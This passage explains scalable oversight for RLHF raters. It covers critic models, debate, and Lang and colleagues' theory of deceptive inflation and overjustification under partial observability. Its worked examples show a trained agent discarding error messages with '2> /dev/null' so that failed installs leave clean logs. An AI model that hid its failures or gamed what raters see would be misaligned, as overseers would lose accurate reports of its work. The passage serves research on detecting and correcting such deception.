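The usual way proposed to help raters is a *critic model*, which reads a piece of work and describes its apparent flaws, preferably giving the exact location of each. The rater then checks these criticisms instead of searching the whole work.

A critic helps because a flaw is often much easier to confirm than to find. A reader with three minutes can't study 3,700 words, but she can read the one paragraph that contradicts an argument. If she is judging a program, the critic can supply an input that crashes it. An agent seeking reward has little reason to produce such evidence against itself, so developers train a separate model to look for it.

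*Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), an early experiment at OpenAI, found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had AI-written critiques. Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading, which Wen and colleagues describe as unusual because most studies of assisted rating have not tested subtle, misleading errors.

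McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid contractors to insert bugs into programs and describe them, so the researchers knew where the bugs were. They then used RLHF to train a critic called CriticGPT. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. It also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these and caught about as many real bugs as it did alone.

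The models in these studies are now old, and AI judges of agent trajectories are in effect their successors. A judge that gives reasons for rejecting a run is acting as a critic. For *SearchAuditor*, Claude Opus 4.6 played this role by proposing places where a run might have gone wrong, and human annotators checked each proposal and could move, relabel or discard it. This made it practical to annotate very long runs, but the model had the correct answer to each question, which a critic in real use would not have.

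The main drawback of AI critics is false alarms. In one *AgentHorizon* task, Opus 4.7 rejected a successful run on the grounds that a copy of some code was in the wrong folder. A rater who trusted that criticism would have penalised the run.

We can estimate how much a warning should worry a rater. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a flaw after a warning = odds before × P(warning | flaw) / P(warning | no flaw).

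GPT-5.5's results on the hard tasks imply that it warns about 90% of bad runs and 28.2% of good ones, so a warning multiplies the odds that a run is bad by about 3.2. If one run in ten is bad, a warning raises the chance from 10% to only about 26%, and the rater would have to investigate nearly four warnings on average to find one bad run. That is still far better than checking ten runs at random, provided each warning points to something she can check quickly.

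### Debate

A single critic can exaggerate because no one contradicts it. In *debate*, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge decides who is right. The winner earns the reward, so each side has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. Supporters hope that keeping a false story consistent is harder than finding a flaw in it.

Several experiments used the same collection of long stories as Wen and colleagues, but only the debaters could read the story, and they chose passages to show the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters, and software checked their quotations against the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. AI judges' accuracy rose from 48% to 76%.

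Any informed adviser might help a judge, so it is fairer to compare debate with a single adviser who argues for one answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) did this with human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing one adviser, whose assigned answer was wrong half the time. An earlier study by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), with only two turns of argument, found no benefit.

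Judges in the better debates still chose the wrong answer in 12% to 16% of cases, even though each question had only two possible answers and a text that showed which was correct. Debaters would have much more to argue about in a 200-step computer task, and some of the evidence might be missing.

Debate can help the judge in cases like the cat picture that may contain a secret message, because an opponent who could decode a message would win by doing so. If a capable opponent searches hard and finds nothing, the judge has reason to believe that the picture contains no message. This reasoning fails if decoding requires a key that only the picture's maker has.

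### When nobody can show the rater the fact

Critics and debaters help when they can lead the rater to something she can check herself. In the earlier example, a robot put a chipped dish back in the cupboard. If the rater has only the video of the table, she can't confirm a critic's claim that the dish is chipped or an opponent's reply that it is fine.

Whether she should believe the critic depends on how it was trained. If it was rewarded whenever a rater accepted its criticism, it can learn to write convincing complaints, just as the same training taught the first model to write convincing arguments. It then does best to report a chip whether or not there is one. The warning is equally likely in both cases, so the ratio in Bayes' rule is 1 and the warning should not change her estimate.

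She could instead rely on the critic's track record. Researchers can measure this by planting flaws, as McAleese and colleagues did, and a critic that was right about hundreds of planted bugs deserves some trust on the next one. But this only works if the critic is as honest about flaws that nobody can check as it is about flaws that somebody will check. Testing that directly would require knowing the answers in the cases nobody can check.

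A critic may find a real error in a long proof that takes a week of study to understand, but a rater with ten minutes can't confirm the error. Critics could break the explanation into smaller steps, which helps if the rater can follow each step and has time for enough of them.

The most promising solution is to let the critic gather new evidence. A critic with access to the agent's computer could open the folder, rerun the program or look up who received a message, and show the rater the result. The *AgentRewardBench* experts did much the same when screenshots weren't enough. This changes what the rater observes, so it can settle questions that argument about the original record could not. It fails if the agent has already deleted or altered the evidence, and the rater must trust that the critic ran the check it reports.

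## The software installer that hides its errors

An agent with access to a computer can easily destroy evidence. On a Linux command line, adding "2> /dev/null" to a command discards its error messages without changing how the command runs.

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent that can hide its errors has to install two pieces of software. One is the driver for an Nvidia graphics card. The other is CUDA, which lets programs run calculations on the card and needs the driver to work. The rater compares runs by reading their logs and never sees the machine. The example is small enough that we can calculate exactly when training on the rater's choices teaches the agent to hide errors.

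### The payoffs

Installing the driver always works and is worth 1 to the rater. Installing CUDA works with probability p, adding 10 to the return if it works and subtracting 5 if it fails. Hiding a failure subtracts a further r from the return, because the rater dislikes having errors kept from her. The numbers below use r = 1, as Lang and colleagues did in their main test runs.

| After installing the driver, the agent | CUDA | Log entry about CUDA | Return |
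|---|---|---|---|
| stops | not attempted | none | 1 |
| installs CUDA with normal logging | works | success message | 11 |
| installs CUDA with normal logging | fails | error message | −4 |
| installs CUDA and discards errors | works | success message | 11 |
| installs CUDA and discards errors | fails | none | −5 |

The trick removes only error messages, so a success still appears in the log. But a hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after installing the driver, even though the failure is worth −5 and stopping is worth 1.

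If p is 0.5, the average return is 1 for stopping, 3.5 for installing CUDA with normal logging, and 3 for installing it and discarding errors. A fully informed rater would want the agent to try CUDA and log whatever happens.

### When hiding errors pays

The rater's *belief*, written B(s|o), is the probability she assigns to trajectory s after seeing observation o. If the log shows that the driver was installed but doesn't mention CUDA, she assigns probability p_hide to a hidden failure and 1 − p_hide to the possibility that the agent stopped.

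The observed return of a trajectory is the return she expects given what she saw:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′|O(s)) G(s′).

Here O(s) is the observation that trajectory s produces, and the sum runs over every trajectory s′ that might have happened. For the silent log, this gives

p_hide × (−5) + (1 − p_hide) × 1 = 1 − 6 p_hide.

A failure with an error message has an observed return of −4. Hiding a failure therefore makes it look better when 1 − 6 p_hide is greater than −4, or equivalently when p_hide is below 5/6. For any penalty r, the threshold is 5/(5 + r).

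Hiding errors is therefore advantageous unless the rater is more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. The chance that CUDA installs correctly doesn't affect this threshold, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not errors are hidden. If the rater penalizes concealment more heavily, the threshold falls, to 50% for r = 5 and 20% for r = 20.

### What standard RLHF maximises

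Suppose p_hide is 0.5, so the silent log looks worth −2. With β = 1, the rater prefers it to a log with an error message 88% of the time. Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything, so with unlimited comparisons the reward model learns G_obs, up to an additive constant, instead of the true return G. Training then favours the policy π with the highest average observed return,

J_obs(π) = Σ P(s|π) G_obs(s),

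where P(s|π) is the probability that the policy produces trajectory s. The rater would want it to maximise J(π), the same average with G in place of G_obs.

| After the driver, with p = 0.5 | J | J_obs if p_hide = 0.5 | J_obs if p_hide = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA, discard errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated rater whose choice probabilities followed the formula exactly. They varied r and p_hide, and the learned policy switched to normal logging at the values the algebra predicts. This checks the mathematics, but not whether real raters hold such beliefs or how easily a language model would discover how to hide errors.

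### Bad gambles

In the table, hiding errors lowers the true average return by only 0.5, all of it from the penalty r. The loss is larger when CUDA is likely to fail.

Trying CUDA is worthwhile only if p is above 1/3. If p is 0.1, stopping is worth 1, while trying CUDA is worth −2.5 on average with normal logging and −3.4 with errors discarded. But if p_hide is 0.5, the observed returns of these three options are −2, −2.5 and −0.7. The agent learns to try CUDA and discard the errors, even though the installation fails nine times in ten, because it gets full credit for a success and only part of the blame for a failure. The rater ends up 4.4 worse off on average than if the agent had stopped.

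A more suspicious rater doesn't solve this. If p_hide is 0.9, stopping looks worth −4.4 to her because she takes the silent log as a sign of concealment. Normal logging looks best, at −2.5, so the agent makes the same bad gamble without hiding errors.

Stopping never looks best to raters, however suspicious they are. If the CUDA installation fails, trying it and discarding the errors leaves the same log as stopping, and if it works, the log is much better.

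### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

To describe these failures in general, Lang and colleagues define two errors for each trajectory:

- The *overestimation error*, E⁺, is G_obs − G if the rater overrates the trajectory, and zero otherwise.
- The *underestimation error*, E⁻, is G − G_obs if she underrates it, and zero otherwise.

Lang and colleagues average the errors over a policy's runs, then compare the policy with a reference policy, normally one that is truly optimal.

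A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher than the reference policy's. With p and p_hide both at 0.5, the policy that discards errors fits this definition. Half its runs end in a hidden failure, which looks worth −2 but is worth −5, so its average overestimation error is 1.5, compared with zero under normal logging.

A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true return, J, than the reference policy. Trying CUDA with normal logging fits this definition when p is 0.1 and p_hide is 0.9. The rater underrates stopping by 5.4. Trying CUDA removes that error, but the true return falls from 1 to −2.5.

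In Daniel Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, who helped define deceptive inflation and overjustification, illustrates them with a child whose parents have told him to clean the house. Sweeping the dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. It is overjustification if he keeps carrying his broom through the living room to show his parents he is working, which slows the cleaning and disturbs them while they try to watch television.

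### Verbose logging

Lang and colleagues' main example of overjustification also involves installing software. The agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. With default settings, the log records a failed NumPy installation but not a successful one. With a "verbose" setting, it also records successes, but the output is longer than the rater wants to read.

Compared with stopping after Python, a successful NumPy installation adds 5 to the value and a failed one subtracts 1. The long log reduces the value of a success by r = 1. When a rater sees a log that doesn't mention NumPy, p_default is the probability they assign to NumPy having installed quietly. The table assumes that the NumPy installation succeeds half the time.

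| After Python | True average | Observed if p_default = 0.1 | Observed if p_default = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Install NumPy, default logging | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install NumPy, verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The agent learns to produce long logs that the rater doesn't want if she is distrustful, and to skip NumPy and get credit for installing it if she is trusting. The behavior switches at p_default = 0.3. She prefers default logging, but it never looks best to her, because a successful installation looks the same as stopping and a failed one looks worse.

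In the test runs, the learned policy matched these predictions except in four cases, where it chose verbose logging although the theory predicted stopping. A likely reason is that the theory assumes a reward model that can give each whole trajectory any score, while the one used in the tests added up scores for individual states. No such sum can exactly reproduce the observed return in this example.

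The trusting case also shows that the word "overjustification" fits some behaviour badly, since an agent can meet the definition without justifying anything. Lang and colleagues classify stopping in this case as both deceptive inflation and overjustification. It counts as overjustification because the rater slightly underrates quiet successes, and an agent that never installs NumPy has none to underrate.

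Filan describes overjustification as a drawback of reasonable caution, since an agent has to prove its honesty only to someone who doubts it. He likens it to costly signalling in economics, where people give something up to demonstrate a quality they really have. Emmons replies that here the person bears the loss, while the agent gets the reward. He thinks overjustification reflects a trade-off between getting the task done and staying informed, rather than a new danger. He also sees a benefit in the incentive behind it, which pushes the agent to reveal what it did well.

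### The theorem

Lang and colleagues' central theorem assumes that observations are *deterministic*, meaning that the same state always produces the same observation. Take two policies:

- π* has the highest possible J, but not the highest J_obs.
- π_obs has the highest possible J_obs, but not the highest J.

Then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*.

The proof starts from the fact that G_obs − G equals E⁺ − E⁻ for every trajectory, because the rater can't overrate and underrate the same one. Averaging this equation over a policy's runs shows that J_obs − J equals the policy's average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error.

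When π_obs replaces π*, J_obs rises and J falls, so the gap between them grows. This requires average overestimation to rise or average underestimation to fall. More overestimation together with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with a lower J is overjustification. In the first installer example, J_obs rises from 3.5 to 4.5 and J falls from 3.5 to 3, so the gap grows by 1.5, all of it from overestimation.

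The theorem does little more than classify failures. It doesn't predict how often they occur or how severe they are. It also compares the policy with the true optimum, which developers don't know in practice.

The argument also applies outside RLHF. Filan suggested that the same trade-off would appear whenever people select what looks good to them, and Emmons thought so too but wanted to check the mathematics. The lemma behind the theorem supports them, because it applies to any two policies where one looks better but performs worse, however the policies were produced.

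### Direct preference optimisation

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which adjusts the policy itself to fit raters' choices. DPO has the same problem. Lang and colleagues rely on a result by Hejna and Sadigh (2023) that a more general family of methods, which includes DPO, converges on a policy that maximises an implicit reward function, the one that best matches the raters' judgments. If those judgments come from incomplete logs, the implicit return is again G_obs, and the theorem still applies.

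### How much depends on the assumptions

Deterministic observations matter because random ones distort the choice frequencies from which RLHF infers returns. Suppose a trajectory looks worth 4 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average observed return of 2. Raters compare it with a trajectory that always looks worth 0. With β = 1, they prefer the first 98% of the time when it looks worth 4 and 50% of the time when it looks worth 0, or 74% overall. Converting 74% back into a difference in returns gives about 1, not 2. RLHF then no longer maximises J_obs, and the theorem doesn't cover the policy it picks.

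The same distortion would arise if half the raters trusted a log with no error messages and the other half didn't. Lang and colleagues assume a single rater with fixed values.

They also assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment and not directly on the agent's actions. This excludes an agent that writes its own reports, such as one that manages somebody's savings and assures him that they are growing, so the model is probably too optimistic.

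The other main assumption is that the rater is Boltzmann-rational, meaning her choices follow the formula with σ and β. Lang and colleagues call this assumption optimistic because they expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. They also show that changing the rater's choice rule can't always help.

Their example also works for a robot with a dirty glass. It can wash the glass with soap, rinse it in cold water, or leave it. Washing is best, but it occasionally fails and leaves the glass visibly dirty. Rinsing always makes the glass look as clean as a successful wash does. The robot doesn't learn to wash, whichever look the rater's choices favour. If they favour glasses that look clean, it learns to rinse, because rinsing gives that look every time. If they favour glasses that look dirty, it learns to leave the glass alone.

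The mathematics allows the rater's belief to be any probability distribution, so it can also describe someone who has the full record but misreads it. Emmons says this partly motivated the work. If an AI can look further ahead in chess than a person, it in a sense sees a fact about the position that the person can't. He adds that the paper proves nothing precise about limited reasoning, so applying the result to the time-limited raters in Wen and colleagues' study is an analogy.

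### A rater who knows the policy

The gap between J_obs and J disappears if the rater knows exactly which policy she is judging, understands the environment and reasons perfectly. She could then calculate the policy's average return without reading any logs.

In the installer example, the rater would have to interpret the same silent log differently for different agents. A silent log means a hidden failure, worth −5, if she knows that the agent always tries CUDA and discards errors, but it is worth 1 if she knows that the agent always stops after installing the driver. A standard reward model can't reproduce this difference, because it gives a trajectory the same score whichever policy produced it.

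She also has to form her beliefs while the policy is still adapting to them. Filan points out that a rater who expects deception gets an agent that overjustifies, while one who expects honesty gets an agent that deceives. With p = 0.5, any p_hide below 5/6 produces an agent that hides every failure, so the correct value would have been 1. Any p_hide above 5/6 produces an agent that logs normally and never leaves a silent log, so she never gets to test her suspicion.

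Emmons and his colleagues considered choosing the rater's beliefs strategically to get better behaviour. In this example, a p_hide of 0.9 gives the right policy when p is 0.5 but leads to the open gamble when p is 0.1, so whoever chose the beliefs would first need to know how likely CUDA is to work.

### Overrated and optimal, underrated and bad

Lang and colleagues show that testing a trained agent by checking whether raters overrate it can mislead in both directions. In their example, an agent chooses among four actions, a, b, c and d. The rater can't tell a from b or c from d, and considers the two actions in each pair equally likely.

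An overrated policy can be optimal. Suppose, for illustration, that the four results are worth 10, 8, 2 and 0, but an attempt at a ends in d half the time. Attempting a is then worth 5 on average, so b is the best choice at 8. The rater overrates b at 9, the average of a and b, but b still looks best to her, so training picks it.

An underrated policy can also be far from optimal. Suppose instead that a, b, c and d are worth 10, −100, 6 and 4, and that d has a small chance of turning into b. Training picks c, which looks worth 5 but is worth 6. The agent avoids a, which is worth 10, because it looks the same as b.

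We need to know how the rater's errors change the ranking of the options, and we can't learn that by checking only the option the agent chose.

### Whether this is deception

Lang and colleagues use the definition of deception from Park and colleagues (2024), the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. They represent the false beliefs by the rise in overestimation and the pursuit by the rise in J_obs. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend anything or to have a model of the rater. A rival definition by Ward and colleagues (2023) includes intention.

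Emmons told Filan that the researchers deliberately left the agent's internal processes out of their definition of deception. They call it deception when an agent learns by trial and error to do things that give people worse beliefs, and this earns it reward.

Filan asked about a case where the rater is bad at forming beliefs, and Emmons described a robot that opens a refrigerator door and whose owner somehow concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. Emmons answered that the definition matches ordinary usage best when the policy comes from training. Training would not favour opening the refrigerator unless doing so earned approval, in which case the robot would learn to do it for that reason.

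This is a sensible answer, but the formal definition doesn't depend on how a policy arose. For example, an author might write a fixed installation script that discards error messages to keep the log tidy. The script can satisfy both conditions if the rater overrates its failures, but few people would call it deceptive.

The choice of reference policy causes another difficulty. In Emmons's example, an agent that does nothing leaves you ignorant of the name on page 79 of a phone book, but it would be odd to call that agent deceptive just because another agent might have read the page aloud. The definition avoids this by counting only beliefs about the return and by comparing the agent with one that does the task optimally. Filan objected that an optimal agent might tell people many things that are hard to explain, and an ordinary agent would then count as deceptive for telling them less. The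 researchers had considered letting users choose the reference policy, but decided that this made it too easy to change what the definition means.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues later studied a related case in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), where an assistant fully shares a person's goals but still sometimes withholds information, for example to give an error-prone person an easier decision. If she knows the assistant's policy, she becomes less certain but her beliefs stay calibrated, so things she considers 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Emmons and colleagues therefore call this "interference" rather than "deception".

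By that standard, the installer deceives the rater. A rater with a p_hide of 0.5 thinks a silent log is as likely to mean a harmless stop as a hidden failure, but the trained agent produces silent logs only by hiding failures. Training selected this behaviour because it gives her that false belief.

"Deception" is therefore a fair word for the effect and for how it arose, but we can't predict from it what the agent would do if circumstances changed. Suppose developers finish training and then start copying all error messages to a second log. An agent that has only learned to discard the messages would keep doing so even though this no longer hides them, whereas one that intends to hide its failures might look for another way.

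## Correcting for what the rater believed

The installer learns to hide errors because standard RLHF treats the rater's judgment as an evaluation of what the agent did instead of what she thought it did. If we knew her beliefs, we could treat the judgment as an evaluation of what she believed had happened. Lang and Forré illustrate this with the robot hand. If a rater approves of the hand hovering because she thinks it is holding the ball, her approval is evidence that she values grasping, and training should reward real grasps.

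Lang and colleagues turned this idea into a training method. It guesses a reward for each state and adds these rewards up to get a return for each trajectory. It then uses the rater's beliefs to calculate the observed returns, and adjusts the rewards until the observed returns predict her choices. The finished reward model scores new trajectories by their actual states, so it needs access to facts that the rater never saw.

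### Why some returns stay hidden

The rater who saw a video of the dinner table rated the run 4 because the table looked spotless, although the robot had chipped a dish and the run was worth only 1. If a spotless table with no damage is worth 5 to her and she thinks there is a 25% chance of hidden damage, her rating is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4. We can write her beliefs as a matrix B, with a row for each observation and a column for each trajectory.

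| The video shows | Glass left behind | All cleared | All cleared, dish chipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| a glass on the table | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a spotless table | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| *True return* | *3* | *5* | *1* |

Multiplying B by the returns (3, 5, 1) gives (3, 4), the values she assigns to the two videos. Her choices depend only on these values, and other returns produce the same values. For example, (3, 4, 4) would describe a rater who doesn't mind chipped dishes, and (3, 3, 7) one who wants the robot to chip them. All three raters would make the same choices at the same rates, so even a learner given the exact B can't tell them apart.

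These alternatives differ from the true returns by multiples of (0, 1, −3), which B maps to zero. The set of all vectors that B maps to zero is called the kernel of B, or ker B. Returns must also be sums of rewards for states, which rules out some vectors in ker B. The matrix Γ adds up the rewards along each trajectory, so its image, im Γ, is the set of return functions that rewards can produce.

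Lang and colleagues prove (as Theorem 5.2) that a return function G̃ fits all of the rater's choice probabilities exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ and c a constant.

They call the set ker B ∩ im Γ the *ambiguity*. The constant does not affect which policy is best, just as with a rater who sees everything, but an element of the ambiguity can. When the ambiguity contains only zero, the rater's choices determine the return as precisely as a fully informed rater's would.

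### One installer is ambiguous and the other isn't

In the CUDA example, a success message looks the same whether or not the agent discarded errors, and either kind of success adds 10 to the return. If the rater considers the two kinds of success equally likely, her choices show only that their average reward is 10. Rewards of 0 for success with normal logging and 20 for success with errors discarded would fit her choices just as well. If CUDA installs half the time, those rewards make discarding errors worth 8 on average and normal logging worth −1.5, so the agent would again hide its failures.

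Requiring returns to be sums of rewards doesn't help here, because neither kind of success occurs in a run with a more revealing log. The silent log is ambiguous too. With p_hide at 0.5, its value of −2 could be the average of 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure, or both could be worth −2. A log of every command would remove both ambiguities, since the rater could see whether the agent had tried to install CUDA and whether it had discarded errors.

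In the NumPy example, a silent log can mean that the agent stopped after installing Python or that NumPy then installed quietly. But other logs reveal how much stopping is worth:

- The agent can do nothing, or it can try to install NumPy without Python and get an error. Comparing these two runs shows that the error costs 1.
- The agent can install Python and then fail to install NumPy, which the log also shows. Rewards add up, so stopping after Python must be worth 1 more than this run.

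If p_default is 0.1, the silent log looks worth 0.5 more than stopping. The rater gives a quiet success only a 10% chance, so the only value that fits is 0.5/0.1 = 5 more than stopping, which is correct.

### Four tests with a simulated rater

Lang and colleagues tested the belief-aware method in four settings. They used a simulated rater and gave the learner that rater's beliefs. The returns below are true averages, measured as in the earlier tables.

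| Setting | Standard RLHF learns to | Belief-aware method learns to | Returns of the two | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA works 50% of the time, p_hide = 0.5 | discard errors | discard errors | 3 and 3 | 3.5 |
| CUDA works 10% of the time, p_hide = 0.9 | install CUDA, normal logging | stop after the driver | −2.5 and 1 | 1 |
| NumPy works 50% of the time, p_default = 0.9 | stop after Python | install NumPy, default logging | 0 and 2 | 2 |
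| NumPy works 50% of the time, p_default = 0.1 | install NumPy, verbose logging | install NumPy, default logging | 1.5 and 2 | 2 |

The belief-aware method found the best action in three of the four settings. One of these was the second CUDA setting, which is as ambiguous as the first, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck. The theory therefore explains only the two NumPy successes. The tests were also easier than real use would be, because the method trained on exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of trajectories. Real developers would have a limited number of answers from people whose beliefs they had to estimate.

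Correcting for the rater's beliefs can make the learned policy worse if several return functions still fit the rater's choices. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some of these functions lead to worse policies than standard RLHF does. They suggest looking for learning methods that act cautiously under this ambiguity.

Even when the correction works, the corrected agent can look worse to the rater than the one it replaces. In the second CUDA setting, stopping is the right decision, but the rater scores the bad gamble higher. Developers who relied on her preference between the two agents would reject the corrected one.

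### Small errors in the belief matrix

In practice, developers will never know a rater's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove (Theorem 5.4) that small errors are tolerable if there is no ambiguity. If the assumed matrix differs from the true one by at most ρ, and ρ is small enough, the inferred return function G̃ satisfies

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q,

where the bars measure the size of a vector and Q is a number that depends on B and Γ. Halving the error in the beliefs halves the bound on the error in the returns.

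Q can be large, though, and the NumPy example shows why. When p_default is 0.9, the silent log looks worth 4.5 more than stopping. Developers who assume 0.85 infer that a quiet success is worth 4.5/0.85 = 5.3, close to the true 5. When p_default is 0.1, the log looks worth only 0.5 more, and developers who assume 0.15, also off by 0.05, infer 3.3. That is less than the 4 that a verbose success is worth, so the agent goes back to writing long logs that the rater doesn't want. The same happens with any assumed value above 0.125.

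A rater who hardly considers a possibility tells us little about how much she values it, and we have to magnify the little she tells us. Unfortunately, the possibilities we most want to learn about may be the ones that raters hardly consider.

### Beliefs about features

The CUDA example has only eight possible trajectories, so we can write out the whole belief matrix. A task with 30 steps and two options at each step has over a billion, too many for a person to have an opinion about each one. Lang and Forré therefore describe a belief as a list of *feature* strengths, such as how many glasses the robot cleared and how likely it is that a dish is chipped. The return is the sum of the strengths, each multiplied by how much the rater likes or dislikes that feature.

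This can reveal how bad damage is even when no rater ever discovers it. Suppose our dinner-table rater also watches a video in which the robot leaves the glass behind and chips a dish in plain view. She values this run at −1 and the run with only the glass left behind at 3, so a chip lowers a run's value by 4. She values the spotless table at 4, which is 1 more than the run with only the glass left behind. Her 25% suspicion of a chip has already lowered that value by 1, so clearing the last glass must add 2. The run with the hidden chip is therefore worth 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, even though she rated its video at 4.

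Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if it leaves no ambiguity. They prove that a model is complete if the feature strengths of every possible trajectory are a weighted sum of the strengths the rater infers from various observations. She may be wrong about many individual trajectories, but she must sometimes believe that each relevant kind of problem is present.

In one of their examples, a reviewer can read all of a program's code but misses a security vulnerability. If she never notices a vulnerability in any program, a return function that rewards vulnerabilities fits her ratings just as well as the true one does. Adding one program whose vulnerability she does notice removes the ambiguity, even if she still misses the first one.

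The method assumes that a problem is equally bad whether or not the rater sees it. This is reasonable for a chipped dish, but the rater in the CUDA example also dislikes having errors hidden from her. Her reactions to errors she can see don't show how much she dislikes that. To show it, she would need to catch the agent hiding an error, or at least suspect it more in some runs than in others.

### Covering the true belief model

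Developers don't have a list of the features that a rater uses. Lang and Forré show that developers can use a different list if their model *covers* hers, meaning that it can reproduce every combination of true returns and ratings that her model allows. If the covering model is also complete, any feature values that fit her ratings give the correct returns. However, a more flexible model may leave more ambiguity than hers would.

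In the worked example, a hand moves around a two-by-two grid and has to press a button. The rater watches from below, so she can see which columns the hand and the button are in but not which rows. She cares only whether the hand is on the button when it presses. The developers' model instead gives each arrangement its own reward, except that arrangements that are rotations or mirror images of each other must have the same reward. This model covers hers and leaves no ambiguity.

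Without that requirement, the model could reward a missed press in one arrangement and penalise it equally in the mirror image. From below, the rater can't tell the two arrangements apart and considers them equally likely, so the errors would cancel out in her ratings. Prior knowledge about what she values can therefore make up for missing observations, but only if it is correct.

### A proposal using foundation models

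Lang and Forré suggest building covering models from *foundation models*, large general-purpose AI models whose internal activity represents many concepts. Their proposal has three steps:

1. Give the model the rater's observation and record its internal activity, after adjusting it to understand no more than the rater does.
2. Fit a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of this activity, to predict her ratings.
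3. Give an unadjusted model the full trajectory and apply the same weights to its activity. The result is the estimated return.

In the robot hand example, the model would learn from the raters' videos that activity representing "the hand is holding the ball" predicts approval. During training, it would take the exact finger positions as input, detect that the hand is holding nothing, and give a low score.

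The first step is the most speculative. If the observation only lacks information, the developers can use the model without adjusting it, because the model lacks that information too. If a rater misunderstands what she sees, the developers have to reproduce her misunderstanding. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They acknowledge that a prompt may change what a model writes without changing its internal activity in the same way.

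The proposal also requires the unadjusted model to be accurate about the facts. For example, the proposal works for scoring an attempted proof only if the model can determine whether the proof is correct.

Even a model that represents everything may not be enough, because it may represent both "the hand is holding the ball" and "the hand seems to be holding the ball from this camera". If the two always occur together in the videos, we can't tell from the ratings which one the raters value. The probe might then reward the appearance, and the robot would learn to hover as before. In Lang and Forré's terms, the model isn't complete. Some of the videos would have to show the hand from an angle that reveals it isn't holding the ball.

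Lang and Forré report no experiments. They encourage tests with simulated raters whose beliefs are known, so that researchers could calculate the ambiguity in advance and check whether it predicts the failures. Their guarantees assume that raters give numerical ratings. Comparisons determine ratings only up to a constant, and for ordinary foundation models this uncertainty can distort the inferred returns in ways that change which policy is best.

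### Judging decisions by their prospects

A belief model describes what a rater thinks happened. Developers also need a model of how she chooses based on that belief, and the usual formula may be wrong about this too. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) discusses the *regret-based* model of Knox and colleagues (2024), in which people judge the quality of the agent's decisions instead of adding up the rewards they see.

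The model replaces the rewards in the formula with *advantages*. The advantage of an action is the expected return from taking it and acting optimally afterwards, minus the expected return from acting optimally from the start. The best action has an advantage of zero, and a mistake has a negative advantage.

Suppose a fully informed rater compares two runs of the NumPy installer. In one, the agent tries to install NumPy with default logging and fails, which is worth −1. In the other, it stops after installing Python, which is worth 0. If she judges by returns and β is 1, she prefers the failed attempt 27% of the time. But trying was the right decision, worth 2 on average, so its advantage is 0 and the advantage of stopping is −2. If she judges by regret, she prefers the failed attempt 88% of the time. Developers who applied the standard formula to these regret-based preferences would conclude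 that a failed installation is worth 2 more than stopping, when it is worth 1 less.

Dandekar and colleagues argue that the regret-based model is also flawed, because it assumes the rater expects the agent to act optimally later on. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but a rater who prefers it may be training a mediocre driver to go near the edge. They therefore propose calculating advantages from the policy the rater *believes* the agent will follow after training.

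They also define the ideal belief for a rater as the one that would lead to the best policy training can produce from the given comparisons. For a simple case, they prove that if the rater's estimate of one action's value differs from the ideal by δ, the trained policy's expected return falls by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount applied to each later step. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 1, the loss is at most 10. The proof assumes that raters compare single steps without random errors and that the learned policy respects every comparison.

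In the simulations, policies usually performed best when the rater's beliefs were closest to the ideal, and assuming a perfect agent often gave worse results. In a study with people, telling participants different things about an agent's abilities changed their preferences by a statistically significant amount. Developers could therefore use such information as an easy way to improve raters' beliefs, although finding the ideal belief may require knowing in advance how the environment works and how training will turn out. A belief model fitted to one group of raters also may not suit another that has heard different things about the agent.

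### Training raters to match the model

Developers can also change how people choose, rather than the formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in three human studies, reported in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They showed participants the quantities that a formula uses, trained them to follow the formula, or changed the wording of the question. Each intervention significantly affected how well people's choices matched the intended formula.

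Showing people the quantities is hard outside an experiment, because the quantities come from the reward function that developers are trying to learn. Training and wording don't have this limitation. But none of the three interventions reveals what happened out of view, so someone who has learned to compare returns perfectly will still overrate the run with the hidden chip.

### Who supplies the belief model

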